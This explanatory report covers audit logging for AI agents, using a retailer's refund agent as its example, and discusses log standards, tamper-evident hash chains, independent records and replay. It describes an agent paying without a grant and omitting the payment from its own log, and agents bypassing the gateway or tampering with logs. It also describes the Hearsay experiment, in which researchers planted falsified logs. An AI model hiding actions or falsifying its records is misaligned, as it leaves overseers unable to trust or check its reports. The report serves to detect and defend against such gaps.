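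*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a paper on software design for agents, proposes a component that writes one log entry before each action and another when the action finishes or fails. If the harness crashes after paying a customer but before writing the second entry, the first still shows an investigator that the agent tried to pay. The paper includes parameters among the things to log, but before a call, its short code sample saves only the time, session, function name and stage. That is understandable in an illustration, but a programmer who copied the sample would get a log of payments without amounts.

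The record also needs to identify the data the agent read, such as the version of the order and the customer's exact message, since someone may edit the order later. It should include configuration changes too. For example, when a manager edits the system prompt, the record should give the old and new revision numbers.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* goes further and asks developers to log reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. These traces can give an investigator useful leads. But they are the model's own account, and can include plausible reasons that had little to do with the action it took. The retailer should store them separately from facts such as the amount paid.

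The Singapore document also divides up the work. Developers build the logging and a way for users to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers adapt the logging to their own operations and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep their records consistent. In the mirror claim, that is the retailer.

### One refund, field by field

Suppose the agent handles the mirror claim in ten actions:

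1. Look up order 7731.
2. Look up earlier refunds on the order.
3. Pass the claim to the fraud agent.
4. Read the customer's photograph and the fraud agent's answer.
5. Request the supervisor's approval.
6. Receive the approval.
7. Call the payment tool, which times out.
8. Check the ledger, which shows no payment.
9. Call the payment tool again, which pays $180.
10. Email the customer.

Here is a good entry for action 9, with invented details:

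| Field | Value | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 9 in run R-2214 | Puts the actions in order; a missing number means a missing entry |
| Stage | Finished | Separates this entry from the one the harness wrote before the call |
| Time | 4 December 2026, 14:22:31 to 14:22:33 | Can be compared with the grant's period of validity |
| Agent | Refund agent, release 3.2 | Leads to the agent description in force |
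| Model | Exact version name from the provider's reply | Shows whether the provider changed the model |
| Principal | Retailer | Identifies whose money the agent was spending |
| Grant | G-102: $180 on order 7731, one use | Leads to the authorization server's record |
| Approval | Supervisor 27, 14:20:05, "Refund $180 on order 7731?" | Shows who approved and what they saw |
| Policy | Authorization record, version 9 | Identifies the rules that applied |
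| Decision | Allowed: $0 refunded earlier + $180 = $180; approval found | Lets an auditor repeat the check |
| Tool | Payment, schema version 4 | Explains what the arguments mean |
| Arguments | Order 7731; 18,000 cents; original card | Shows what the agent asked for |
| Result | Paid, payment number P-88213 | Shows what happened, and leads to the ledger |
| Retry | Second attempt, after action 7 | Warns of a possible double payment |
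| Error | None | Distinguishes a clean result from a partial failure |
| Data read | Order 7731, revision 2; message M-310; photograph F-12; fraud answer A-77 | Identifies what the model had in front of it |
| Trace identifier | 32 characters, the same throughout the run | Links this entry to other systems' records |

The harness creates the trace identifier when the run starts and sends it with every request. If the gateway, the payment service and the fraud company all save it, an investigator can search each system for the same 32 characters and piece together the whole claim. Otherwise the investigator has to match entries by time and amount, which fails if two customers get $180 in the same minute. A shared identifier doesn't prove that the entries belong together, since a faulty harness could send the wrong one. The payment number is a useful second link because the payment service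 issues it rather than the harness.

The decision field includes the arithmetic because the limit applies to the order's total refunds. If the entry said only "allowed", the auditor would have to work out what the ledger contained at 14:22. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a checking program that saves the result of every rule, along with the call's input, the policy version and an identifier that matches the request to its record. The auditor can then see, for example, that a refund was within the $500 ceiling but needed approval under another rule.

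### Five dimensions of an auditable record

Nian and colleagues say an auditor needs five pieces of information to judge an action, and they derive one dimension of auditability from each.

| Dimension | Question | How the mirror refund's record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It lists a payment without an amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits the first, failed attempt |
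| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the action complied? | It lacks a field that a rule depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It shows the agent but not the supervisor |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Someone could have edited it unnoticed |

A record can fail on any one of these dimensions while doing well on the others. Nian and colleagues argue that the list is complete, because other candidates either fall under one of the five or, like privacy, limit how an organization may collect the evidence. They admit that they have no formal proof and that agents with physical bodies might need another dimension.

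They also define measures for each dimension. For action recoverability, let *A* be the set of relevant actions that occurred and *C* the subset that left any trace in the record. The action coverage rate is |*C*| / |*A*|. For each action *i* in *C*, let *Fᵢ* be the fields needed to reconstruct its outside effect and *Sᵢ* the recorded fields. Record fidelity is the average of |*Fᵢ* ∩ *Sᵢ*| / |*Fᵢ*| over the actions in *C*.

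Suppose the retailer had a worse logger during the mirror claim. It writes nothing when a call times out, so it misses action 7, and it never saves a call's arguments. Nine of the ten actions are in the record, so coverage is 9/10 = 0.9.

If each action needs five fields (its name, arguments, result, time and grant), the nine recorded actions need 45. The logger kept 36, four for each action, so fidelity is 0.8.

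The fidelity score is higher than it should be here because it leaves out the missing action. The ten actions needed 50 fields, and the record has 36 of them, or 72%. Fidelity would still be 0.8 if the logger had also lost action 8. The measure also gives every field equal weight, so a log without amounts scores the same as a log without times.

Coverage is hard to measure in practice because somebody has to know how many actions occurred. In a simulated shop, the tester can count them. In live use, the retailer could compare the run record with the payment service's ledger, but that would reveal only payments missing from the record. If the record omitted a blocked attempt to pay $900, the ledger would not show it either.

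To measure lifecycle coverage, Nian and colleagues divide a run into segments of consecutive steps in the same phase. Lifecycle phase coverage is the fraction of segments that an auditor can identify from the record. Gap burden is the total length of the segments the auditor can't identify, measured in steps or time. It is needed because phase coverage counts a missing segment the same way whether it lasted one step or a thousand. The mirror claim has six segments: lookup (actions 1–2), fraud check (3–4), approval (5–6), payment (7), retry (8–9) and notification (10). Without action 7 in the record, an auditor can identify five of the six, so phase coverage is about 0.83 and gap burden is one step.

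A segment might be absent from the record because it never happened. Nian and colleagues suggest that the harness may have to mark the start and end of each phase, and leave this as an open problem. The action numbers in the sample entry would help, because an auditor who saw action 6 followed by action 8 would know to ask about action 7.

### How one missing field can defeat a policy check

Policy checkability depends on what the retailer wants to check. Suppose there are four rules:

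- Refunds on an order stay within the limits in version 9.
- The agent uses only the tools on its list.
- The agent never pays before the fraud check has answered.
- The agent takes every action under a grant.

The auditor can check the last three rules using the names, results, times and grants in the poor log, but can't check the first because it depends on the amount, which was in the arguments that the log omits. Nian and colleagues call the share of rules that can be checked the structural policy decidability rate, which here is 3/4 = 0.75.

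They state the general point as a proposition. Let *F* be the set of fields that a policy requires. If some field in *F* is absent from every entry that could help decide the policy, the result is undecidable rather than "comply" or "violate". The proof takes one line, since a decision requires every field in *F* and one is missing. They concede that this is not a deep result, but its consequence is serious. The retailer could log ten million refunds and still be unable to check any of them against the limit, and no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace anywhere.

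The retailer may be able to get the amounts from the ledger, using the payment number included with each result in the log. If the auditor can treat the ledger as part of the record, they can determine whether completed payments followed the first rule.

The proposition doesn't work in reverse. If the logger kept the amounts of nine refunds and lost the tenth, the field would exist in the record and the proposition would not apply, but the auditor still couldn't confirm that all ten refunds were within the limit. A rule can also appear satisfied because the record is incomplete. If the missing action had been a payment made before the fraud check returned a result, the poor log would still show that the agent had followed the third rule. A decidability rate should therefore never appear without the coverage rate.

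Nian and colleagues also measure detection latency, the time from a violation until someone could first detect it from the record. If the agent overpays a customer at 14:00 and the ledger reaches the auditors at 22:00, the latency is eight hours, even if nobody reads the ledger until Monday.

A run counts as auditable if its scores meet thresholds that the deployer sets, but there is no evidence yet on what those thresholds should be. A decidability threshold of 0.75 would pass the poor log, even though that log leaves the refund limit undecidable, and this is probably the rule the retailer cares about most. It would be safer to list the essential rules and require every one to be decidable.

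Before the agent goes live, the retailer can take each rule in the authorization record and list the fields needed to check it. Mavračić's Policy Cards include a line for this in each rule. Some rules can't be checked from fields alone. Version 7 requires the harness to hand over any complaint that reports an injury, but no field can establish whether "my hand is still sore" reports one. Nian and colleagues limit their measures to rules that software can check. For the injury rule, the retailer should keep the customer's message so that a person can judge.

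### What a fuller record costs

A thorough record need not slow the agent down much. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts tool calls and saves each one's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. It stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Aegis recorded blocked and pending calls as separate states but did not capture the full chain of delegation behind a call.

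The same research group built Aegis. Nobody has yet measured all five dimensions on one deployed agent, and the test covers only speed. Storing every message and photograph costs money and creates privacy duties, which affect how long the retailer may keep these records.

The group proposes an Auditability Card that would tell buyers what an agent records. The card has one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. The sample answer to the sixth question is that Aegis has no built-in recovery. The retailer could ask its agent's developer to attach such a card to the agent description, so that it learns about missing arguments before signing a contract instead of during a dispute.

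### The IETF draft's seven fields

The July draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires every deployment to keep an audit log of authorization decisions. At a minimum, the events in it must record:

1. the agent's authenticated identifier
2. the user or system it acts for, if there is one
3. the tool or resource
4. the requested action and the authorization decision
5. the time and an identifier that links related events
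6. any security check or risk level that influenced the decision
7. any withdrawal of access or other remedy, and its cause

For action 9, such a log would show that the refund agent requested a refund from the payment tool on the retailer's behalf at 14:22:31, and that the gateway allowed it. It might not show the amount, since the draft doesn't specify how much detail "action requested" includes. It also wouldn't have to show whether the payment went through. Under the draft, organizations should keep numbered versions of their policies, but the version number is not among the seven fields, so an auditor might have to infer it from the date.

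These choices are reasonable for a document about access. But Kasselman and colleagues also recommend that operators be able to reconstruct an agent's whole task, including the resulting actions, and the seven fields are not enough for that. The working group's version of the draft may list different fields.

The draft recommends that services log a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself, because anyone who reads a complete token in the log might be able to use it.

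### OpenTelemetry

Many companies already collect technical data about their software through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes the data's names and formats. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation from start to end. Spans that share a trace identifier form a trace, so a trace of the mirror claim would show each tool call and how long it took.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for running a tool. The span includes the tool's name, an identifier for the call, and the type of error if the call failed. The arguments and result are optional, and software should leave them out by default because they may contain sensitive information. The same applies to the system prompt and the messages. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing this content separately, under its own access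 controls, and putting a reference to it in the span.

If the retailer keeps the default settings, its log could therefore be worse than the poor log. A default span for a tool call has only two of the five fields in the worked example, the name and the time, so fidelity would be 0.4. Turning on arguments and results would raise it to 0.8. The retailer would have to add the grant as a custom field.

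OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add the agent's name and version, the conversation's identifier, and two fields for the model. One field records the model that the harness requested, such as "gpt-4", and the other records the model that answered, such as "gpt-4-0613". Recording both helps an investigator who suspects that a provider changed something. The conventions have no field for the principal, an approval or an authorization decision. TinyFish similarly criticizes them for identifying the software that ran but not who authorized it or under what constraints.

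These omissions make sense for OpenTelemetry's main users, who are engineers looking for slow or broken software. Engineers also often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A 10% sample is enough to find a slow tool, but it would give the retailer an action coverage rate of about 0.1.

The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that they remained in "Development" status, with no public date for a stable version. Recent releases had added tool-call details and conventions for the Model Context Protocol. OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for the AI conventions, and TrueFoundry, a software vendor, also describes that repository as in development. The retailer should save the conventions' version number with its data, because a renamed field could otherwise look like a missing one.

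### The Model Context Protocol

When the refund agent calls the payment tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the request contains the tool's name and arguments, and the reply contains the result. MCP carries the information an auditor needs but doesn't require anyone to keep it. Duraphe criticized MCP for this in September 2026, while crediting its latest release with better central control over which systems an agent can access.

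MCP's Logging feature let a tool's server send the harness log messages about anything the server's programmer thought worth reporting. The release of 28 July deprecated it, so new software shouldn't use it. It will keep working for at least twelve months, according to the announcement on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal to retire it, established tools such as OpenTelemetry do the job better. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a guide for Python programmers, confirms that nothing inside the protocol replaces it.

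The loss matters little for audits, because the feature never defined what a record of a payment should contain. The criticism about tracing is now only partly fair. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog (2026), the July release documented a standard place in each request for the trace identifier, so the harness and the payment tool can link their records if both save it.

Other changes in the release could catch the retailer out:

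- MCP no longer has session identifiers. A log that used them to group an agent's calls needs another identifier, such as the run number.
- If a connection breaks before the reply arrives, the harness must send the request again under a new request number. Actions 7 and 9 could then look like two unrelated payments, which is why the sample entry has a retry field.
- The tool's name now also appears in the request's header, so a gateway can check it without opening the message. The amount is still in the message itself, and a gateway that logged only headers would miss it.

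| Information | IETF draft, July 2026 | OpenTelemetry, spring 2026 | MCP, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Required | Name and version, if available | Harness software should identify itself |
| Principal | Required, if there is one | No field | No log field |
| Arguments | Not listed separately | Off by default | In the request, but nobody has to save them |
| Result | Not listed | Off by default | In the reply, but nobody has to save it |
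| Decision to allow or refuse | Required | No field | No log field |
| Link to other records | Required | Trace identifier | Standard place for a trace identifier |

The retailer can combine the three by logging the draft's seven fields at the gateway, recording the calls in OpenTelemetry with capture of arguments and results turned on, and using MCP to pass the trace identifier between them. The retailer would still have to add the approval text and the policy version itself.

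### Audit trails for models

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian proposed a different kind of record in *Audit trails for accountability in large language models* (2026). According to Nian and colleagues, the record covers five stages of a model's life, including pretraining, fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring. Each event has a name, such as "FineTuneStart" or "DeploymentCompleted", and identifies who acted. The trail is strongly protected against tampering and includes governance checkpoints, but no program checks its events against a policy.

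An investigator could use this trail to find out who released the model behind the refund agent and when. It doesn't record tool calls, retries, approvals during a run or hand-overs between agents, so it would contain nothing about the mirror. Nian and colleagues are promoting an alternative but describe the two approaches as complementary, which seems right. If refunds started going wrong on a particular day, the run record would show which model version answered each request, and the model's trail could show whether its developer had fine-tuned it just before. The retailer would need the developer's cooperation to see that trail.

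## Making the run record trustworthy

The sample entry for the mirror refund records a payment of $180 at 14:22. Before relying on it, an auditor has to find out whether anyone changed the entry later, whether it was true when the harness wrote it, and whether the record is missing anything. Zhao and colleagues note that companies often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails. But the techniques behind these logs address only the first question.

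### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection from level 0 to level 3. Three entries from the mirror claim show how the levels differ:

1. The agent requests a payment of $180, and the call times out.
2. The agent checks the ledger and finds no payment.
3. The agent requests the payment again, and the customer receives $180.

A level 0 log is an ordinary file or database table. Anyone who can write to it can delete the first entry without leaving a trace. A level 1 log is append-only, so software can add entries but cannot delete or reorder them. Storage administrators can usually switch this protection off. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders still have to trust the operator if an append-only log stays within the operator's own systems.

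Level 2 adds a hash chain, in which the program stores a hash with each entry and computes it from that entry and the previous hash. If *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ are the entries, *H* is the hash function and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value, then:

- *h*₁ = *H*(*h*₀, *e*₁)
- *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *e*₂)
- *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂, *e*₃)

If someone later changes the second entry to "ledger unavailable", an auditor who recomputes the chain gets a different *h*₂ and therefore a different *h*₃, and neither matches the stored value. Deleting the first or second entry also breaks the chain, but deleting the third leaves two entries that still form a valid chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. A plain hash chain exposed them at every position except the last entry.

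Someone with full access could also change an entry and recompute every hash after it. Level 3 makes this harder by adding digital signatures. An intruder without the secret key cannot sign the altered chain, but the retailer can if it keeps the key on its own servers.

None of these levels ensures that an entry is true. If the harness logged a failed payment as "paid", the chain and the signature would protect the false entry just as well as a true one.

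### Events that never reach the log

Some entries go missing by accident. In an example from *No Decision Without a Record*, a checking program approves a $450 refund just before its database crashes and loses the last few seconds of writes. The customer gets the money, and the hash chain still verifies because losing the latest entries only shortens it. The paper also reports that in five test runs with a database that confirmed entries before saving them to disk, crashes erased seven decisions and every chain still verified.

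The remedy is to save each decision before answering the agent, and to give no answer if saving fails. With this order, the record contained every decision the program returned in 70 runs covering 13 kinds of failure and 155,946 requests. This is slower because each decision has to wait for the previous one to reach the disk. On the test laptop, one customer's log could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second. The retailer would hardly notice the delay, since 10,000 refunds a month at ten actions each average one action every 26 seconds.

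The safer order can produce the opposite error. In 287 cases, the program recorded a decision but the agent's software never received an answer, so an entry that reads "allowed" does not prove that a payment happened. By default, the product in the study lets an action go ahead when no answer comes and saves a note that nobody checked it. That would be the wrong setting for refunds.

Deliberate omissions are harder to deal with. Zhao and colleagues prove that an auditor who has only the agent's own log cannot confirm that the agent followed a rule. Applied to a rule that every refund needs a grant, their argument runs as follows:

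1. In one possible history, the agent pays two refunds, both with valid grants, and logs both.
2. In another, it pays the same two refunds and a third without a grant, and leaves the third out of the log.
3. The two histories produce identical logs.
4. A check that reads only the log must therefore give the same verdict on both.
5. "The agent complied" would be wrong about the second history, and "the agent broke the rule" would be wrong about the first.

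A sound check, one that never gives a wrong verdict, can only return an inconclusive result. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the signed log is also the same in both histories. Giving an outside party a copy of the latest hash wouldn't help either, because the third refund was never in the chain.

A second record can distinguish the two histories. If the payment processor, the outside company that moves the retailer's money, logged three refunds, the auditor would know that the third had happened. A complete list of grants would then show that the agent had no permission to make it. The auditor can prove a violation with one unauthorized payment, but has to rule out every possible hidden payment to confirm compliance.

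The proof assumes that the agent's team may omit actions but never invents them, and that the second record is accurate. Real logs can also contain invented entries, which make the auditor's job even harder.

### The Hearsay experiment

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding harness, and made the harness write a false log on 28 runs. The log omitted something the model had written on 14 runs and included something the model had not written on the other 14. The hash chain passed verification on all 28.

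They also kept a second log, outside the harness, of every message between harness and model, every program the harness started and every file that changed. Comparing the two logs in both directions exposed all 28 falsehoods, which were either real events missing from the harness's log or invented events that appeared only there.

That was an easy test, with one harness and falsehoods the researchers planted themselves. In a harder test, they collected 84 new logs from three harnesses running on GPT-5.5 and made 66 altered copies, each with one change. They had fixed the comparison rules before any of these logs existed. The comparison caught 64 of the 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 originals. On an earlier set of logs, it caught 109 of 115 alterations, but the false-alarm rate is less certain. It flagged 37 of the 115 originals under the exemptions the researchers had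 named in advance, and only one after they added exemptions for harmless differences they found in the logs.

Careful reading was a poor substitute for a second log. The best of three AI models flagged 49% of altered logs as altered, but also 5% of the originals. Human readers, taking the majority of three for each log, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. The same three models could name the software fault the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs, so a reader can understand a log well and still not notice that someone has changed it.

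The comparison also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When GPT-5.5 sent several at once, the harness rejected them and logged neither the calls nor the rejection. Including other rejected calls, the logs were missing 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent, across 19 of 28 runs. A harness that doesn't log rejected calls could omit what the retailer's auditor needs to see, such as a refused request for $600.

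Dai and colleagues then used a language model to inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. The survey did not cover products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

The experiments covered five harnesses and 14 coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, so they do not show how well the method works for long runs or customer service. In the form the researchers used, the outside log took 2.78 times as much storage as the logs it checks. Stored differently, it would need slightly more than those logs. Whoever runs the outside log could rewrite it, but the model provider keeps its own copy of each call. For the 84 runs, these copies matched the outside log on all 708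 calls.

Another weakness, which matters more for the retailer, is that a harness can send the model the same false result that it writes in its log. A log of the messages between the harness and the model will then match the harness's own log. The researchers built such a harness for software tests, and only the record of how each test program had ended revealed the false results. If the retailer's harness reported a failed payment to the model as successful, the payment processor's log would be the one to check.

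### Sending every action through a gateway

The gateway that enforces the refund limits can write a second log that includes the calls it refuses. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent recorders at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to memory, and hand-overs of authority. Each recorder numbers the events on its own channel, so a missing number is visible as soon as the next entry arrives.

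The recorder has to number the actions itself. If the harness numbers its own actions, as in the mirror claim, it can leave out a payment and give that payment's number to the next action.

Numbering also can't be used to detect actions that bypass the gateway. Sardianos and colleagues therefore want the deployer, before the agent starts work, to publish a signed list of the channels it records and the ones it knows it does not. An investigator could then tell whether a missing log had disappeared or never existed. HANSARD is still a design and has no test results.

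Aegis, the program that Nian and colleagues tested, wrote signed, hash-chained records (level 3) and added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds per call. It added no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls.

It is harder to prevent an agent from bypassing the gateway. Nian and colleagues ran a security scanner on six open-source agent projects and got 617 findings, 269 of them classed as critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model, which an attacker may be able to use to run commands or extract data. Kaptein and colleagues concede that an agent that can run arbitrary commands may get around the gateway. Such an agent may also tamper with a log on the same machine. The scanner placed only 134 findings in its highest confidence tier, and it looked for security problems rather than missing log entries. The count is therefore a warning about the software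 these projects start from, but it is little guide to how often their logs are wrong.

### Receipts from the receiving service

The service that receives a request is well placed to record it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for every call it handles. For a refund, the payment processor would sign a short record of the action, its result and the time. It would encrypt the receipt so that only the retailer could read it, and publish it in a public append-only log. Someone who took over the refund agent could not forge a receipt without the processor's key.

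In tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28, not counting the time to send it to the public log. A receipt contains hashes of the request and the response instead of their contents. Unless the processor chose to add the amount to the receipt, the retailer would need its own copy of the request to learn that the refund was for $180. It could then use the receipt to confirm that this copy was genuine.

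Each receipt proves something about one call, but a set of receipts may be incomplete. The public log could return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests downloading the whole log or publishing in several logs. An agent that acts without calling a participating service produces no receipt, and a dishonest service could sign a false one.

The larger obstacle is that no service issues these receipts. Figuera admits that services have no reason to start until a law, a payment system or their customers require it. For refunds, the retailer can already get much of the benefit from the processor's ordinary transaction log.

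### Anchoring the log outside the company

The retailer might also worry that the fraud-check company will rewrite its log after a dispute begins. Anchoring limits this risk by placing a hash of the log where its owner cannot change it. Bindschaedler and colleagues group every 100 events into a Merkle tree. A program hashes the events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash covers them all. They combine that hash with the previous group's hash and publish the result on a blockchain. The fraud-check company could later prove that one event belonged to the group without revealing the other 99.

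Anchoring also exposes a company that shows different histories to different people. Each version can have a valid chain, but only one will match the published hashes. In the tests, anchoring caught all of the forged histories, while a hash chain or Merkle tree without it caught none.

Recording an event this way took about 48 microseconds. At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The retailer's agent takes about 100,000 actions a month, so even a small shop could afford the cheaper network. An intruder can still rewrite any events recorded since the last published hash. At one action every 26 seconds, a group of 100 takes about 43 minutes to fill, so the retailer might prefer smaller groups.

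A blockchain is most useful when the parties have not agreed on anyone to hold the hashes. If the retailer and the fraud company can agree in advance on a timestamping service or an auditor, using one would be simpler. Either way, anchoring protects only the events that reach the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not aim for completeness, and suggest special hardware that could prove to outsiders that the gateway was running unmodified software.

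### When the logs are missing

Sometimes an investigator has only the text that the agents produced. If a customer forwards an email that demands a police report, the retailer may want to know whether its refund agent or its fraud agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's wording, which someone with the right key can detect later. In tests with four to six agents, it matched 82% to 87% of the tokens (short pieces of text) to the correct agent. When the researchers removed everything that identified the agents, the method still attributed 21.5% to 24.5% correctly, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives.

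This could give an investigator a lead, but it could not show whether a refund followed the rules. It also has to be in place before the text is written, so it cannot help a retailer that did not set it up beforehand. As with Aegis, the research group built this method and the security scanner itself, and its results still need independent replication.

### Reconciling the refund log

The payment processor's log is the retailer's best independent record, meaning one written by a system that neither the agent nor its operating team controls. Each morning, someone outside that team could download the previous day's refunds directly from the processor, because an export prepared by the team might leave out the same refunds as the agent's log.

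Software would then match the two logs by payment number, compare the orders and amounts, and list whatever remains on either side. Suppose three orders on 4 December looked like this:

| Order | Agent's log | Processor's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7731 | One attempt timed out; the next paid $180 | One refund of $180 | The logs agree, and the customer got the money once |
| 7745 | Paid $45 | Nothing | The agent's log contains a payment that may never have happened |
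| 7752 | Nothing | One refund of $45 | The agent's log is missing a payment |

Both logs add up to $225, so a comparison of daily totals would miss both problems.

For order 7745, staff should first check the next day's file, in case the processor posted the refund after midnight. If the refund is not there either, the customer may have received an email about money that never arrived. For order 7752, the agent may have paid by a route the harness does not log, or the harness may have lost the entry. An employee may also have used the agent's login. Giving the agent separate credentials would help show whether this happened, if the processor records which credentials were used for each request.

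Even if every line matched, the auditor would still have to find a grant for each payment. The retailer needs the gateway's log instead of the processor's for refused requests, and the mail provider's log for emails. For the model's own messages, it can use the model provider's copies.

Some actions leave no trace outside the company. If the agent could issue store credit by changing a number in the retailer's database, the only other record would be the database's log. That log would count as independent only if a different team controlled it. If no such team exists, the retailer should note in the authorization record that nobody can independently check store credit, and lower the limit for it.

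## Reproducing a chain of decisions

The reconciled logs can establish that the agent paid $180 on order 7731. An auditor may also want to know how the agent decided on that payment and whether it would decide the same way again. Answering either question requires a replay, which means reconstructing or repeating a run from its record under stated conditions. The conditions matter because "we replayed the claim" can describe three different tasks.

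### Playback, controlled replay and live rerun

In a playback, the harness runs again, but instead of calling the model or a tool, it receives the response saved from the original run. The auditor can follow the mirror claim through its ten actions and see what was in the model's context when it requested approval.

In a controlled replay, the model runs again while the tools return frozen data, so the agent receives the order, the photograph and the ledger as they stood on 4 December. The original refund was typical if the model chooses it in 19 of 20 attempts, but unusual if it does so in only 3.

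A live rerun uses the current model and tools. Rerunning order 7731 would reveal little about the original decision, because the ledger now contains a $180 refund and a careful agent should refuse to pay another. The agent might still pay twice, so staff should connect the rerun to a test copy of the payment service.

| | Playback | Controlled replay | Live rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Saved responses | Runs again | Runs again |
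| Tools | Saved responses | Frozen copy of the shop's data | Today's data |
| Materials | Every model and tool response, in order; the harness code and its configuration | Exact context, model version, settings, tool versions, a copy of the outside data | The customer's message and the current agent |
| Can show | What the harness did with the responses it received | How often this model makes this decision on this evidence | How the agent would treat such a claim now |
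| Cannot show | Whether the model would respond that way again | What happened on 4 December | Why the agent paid on 4 December |

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) points out that in a controlled replay the model may make a call it did not make the first time, such as a request for the customer's earlier orders, and a list of ten saved responses will not include a result for it. The retailer therefore needs a working copy of the data, or at least a rule for calls that match no saved response. It also has to reset the copy between attempts, or the refund from the first attempt will still be in the data during the second.

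Playback doesn't require a predictable model, but it does require a complete recording. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets four conditions:

- The code and its configuration stay fixed.
- The software around the model always does the same thing when it gets the same inputs.
- The recorder captured every response, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
- The replay software checks both the position and the content of each request before it returns a saved response.

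*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that ends a playback with an error as soon as anything diverges. During recording, however, the agent keeps working by default if the recorder fails, so that a recorder fault never interrupts the business. That is reasonable for many agents, but the retailer could pay refunds that it can't play back. The NovaFabric report contains no new experiments, and its author has not yet re-evaluated the tool replay.

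### Replaying a run from its log

Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, gives a replay algorithm in some detail. It belongs to ActiveGraph, software for running agents that treats the log as the only source of truth about the agent's state. Pieces of code called behaviors react to events in the log, call models or tools, and add new events. A replay works like this:

1. Start with an empty state and apply the log's events in order.
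2. When a behavior needs the model, hash the whole request: system message, user messages, model name, tool definitions and required output format.
3. When a behavior needs a tool, hash the tool's name and arguments.
4. If the hash matches a saved request, return the saved response without making a new call.

In permissive mode, which is the default for loading a run, a request with no match goes out as a fresh call, and the response becomes a new event. The retailer's developers can therefore edit one prompt and reuse every saved response that the edit doesn't affect. Permissive mode is wrong for an audit because the result may mix old responses with new ones.

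In strict mode, ActiveGraph runs the behaviors again and compares each new event with the recorded one. It stops at the first event that differs and identifies it. Strict mode also catches behaviors that break ActiveGraph's rules against reading the clock, generating random numbers, depending on global data that can change, or contacting the outside world except through logged calls.

Suppose the refund agent's code reads the computer's clock to check that an approval is less than 30 minutes old. On 4 December the approval is about two minutes old, and the payment goes ahead. In a strict replay in January, the same approval looks a month old, so the code rejects it and the replay stops. Using the time saved with the event instead of the current time fixes this.

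In the mirror claim, actions 7 and 9 called the same payment tool with the same arguments, but one timed out and the other paid. A hash of the tool name and arguments is identical for both calls, so it can't determine which response to return. *Repair or Resample?* solves this with a position check.

Nakajima's demonstration researches three companies and produces 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs produced identical logs, but both used prepared responses throughout, so the demonstration tests the replay machinery and not a live model. Nakajima states that the guarantee covers only rebuilding a run from its log, and that running the agent again may produce a different result.

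A successful strict replay therefore shows that the log and the code are consistent, but not that the saved responses are genuine. Verifying the responses depends on the protections and independent records described earlier.

### Why the same request can get a different answer

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of token is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. Even at zero, hosted models often give different answers to identical requests.

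One cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

The order changes because a server processes requests from many customers together in batches. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The retailer's agent could therefore judge a photograph differently depending on how many requests the provider's other customers were sending at the time.

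The differences are tiny, and usually matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. But each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed token can change the rest of the text. Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors also changes responses, especially in models that write out long reasoning.

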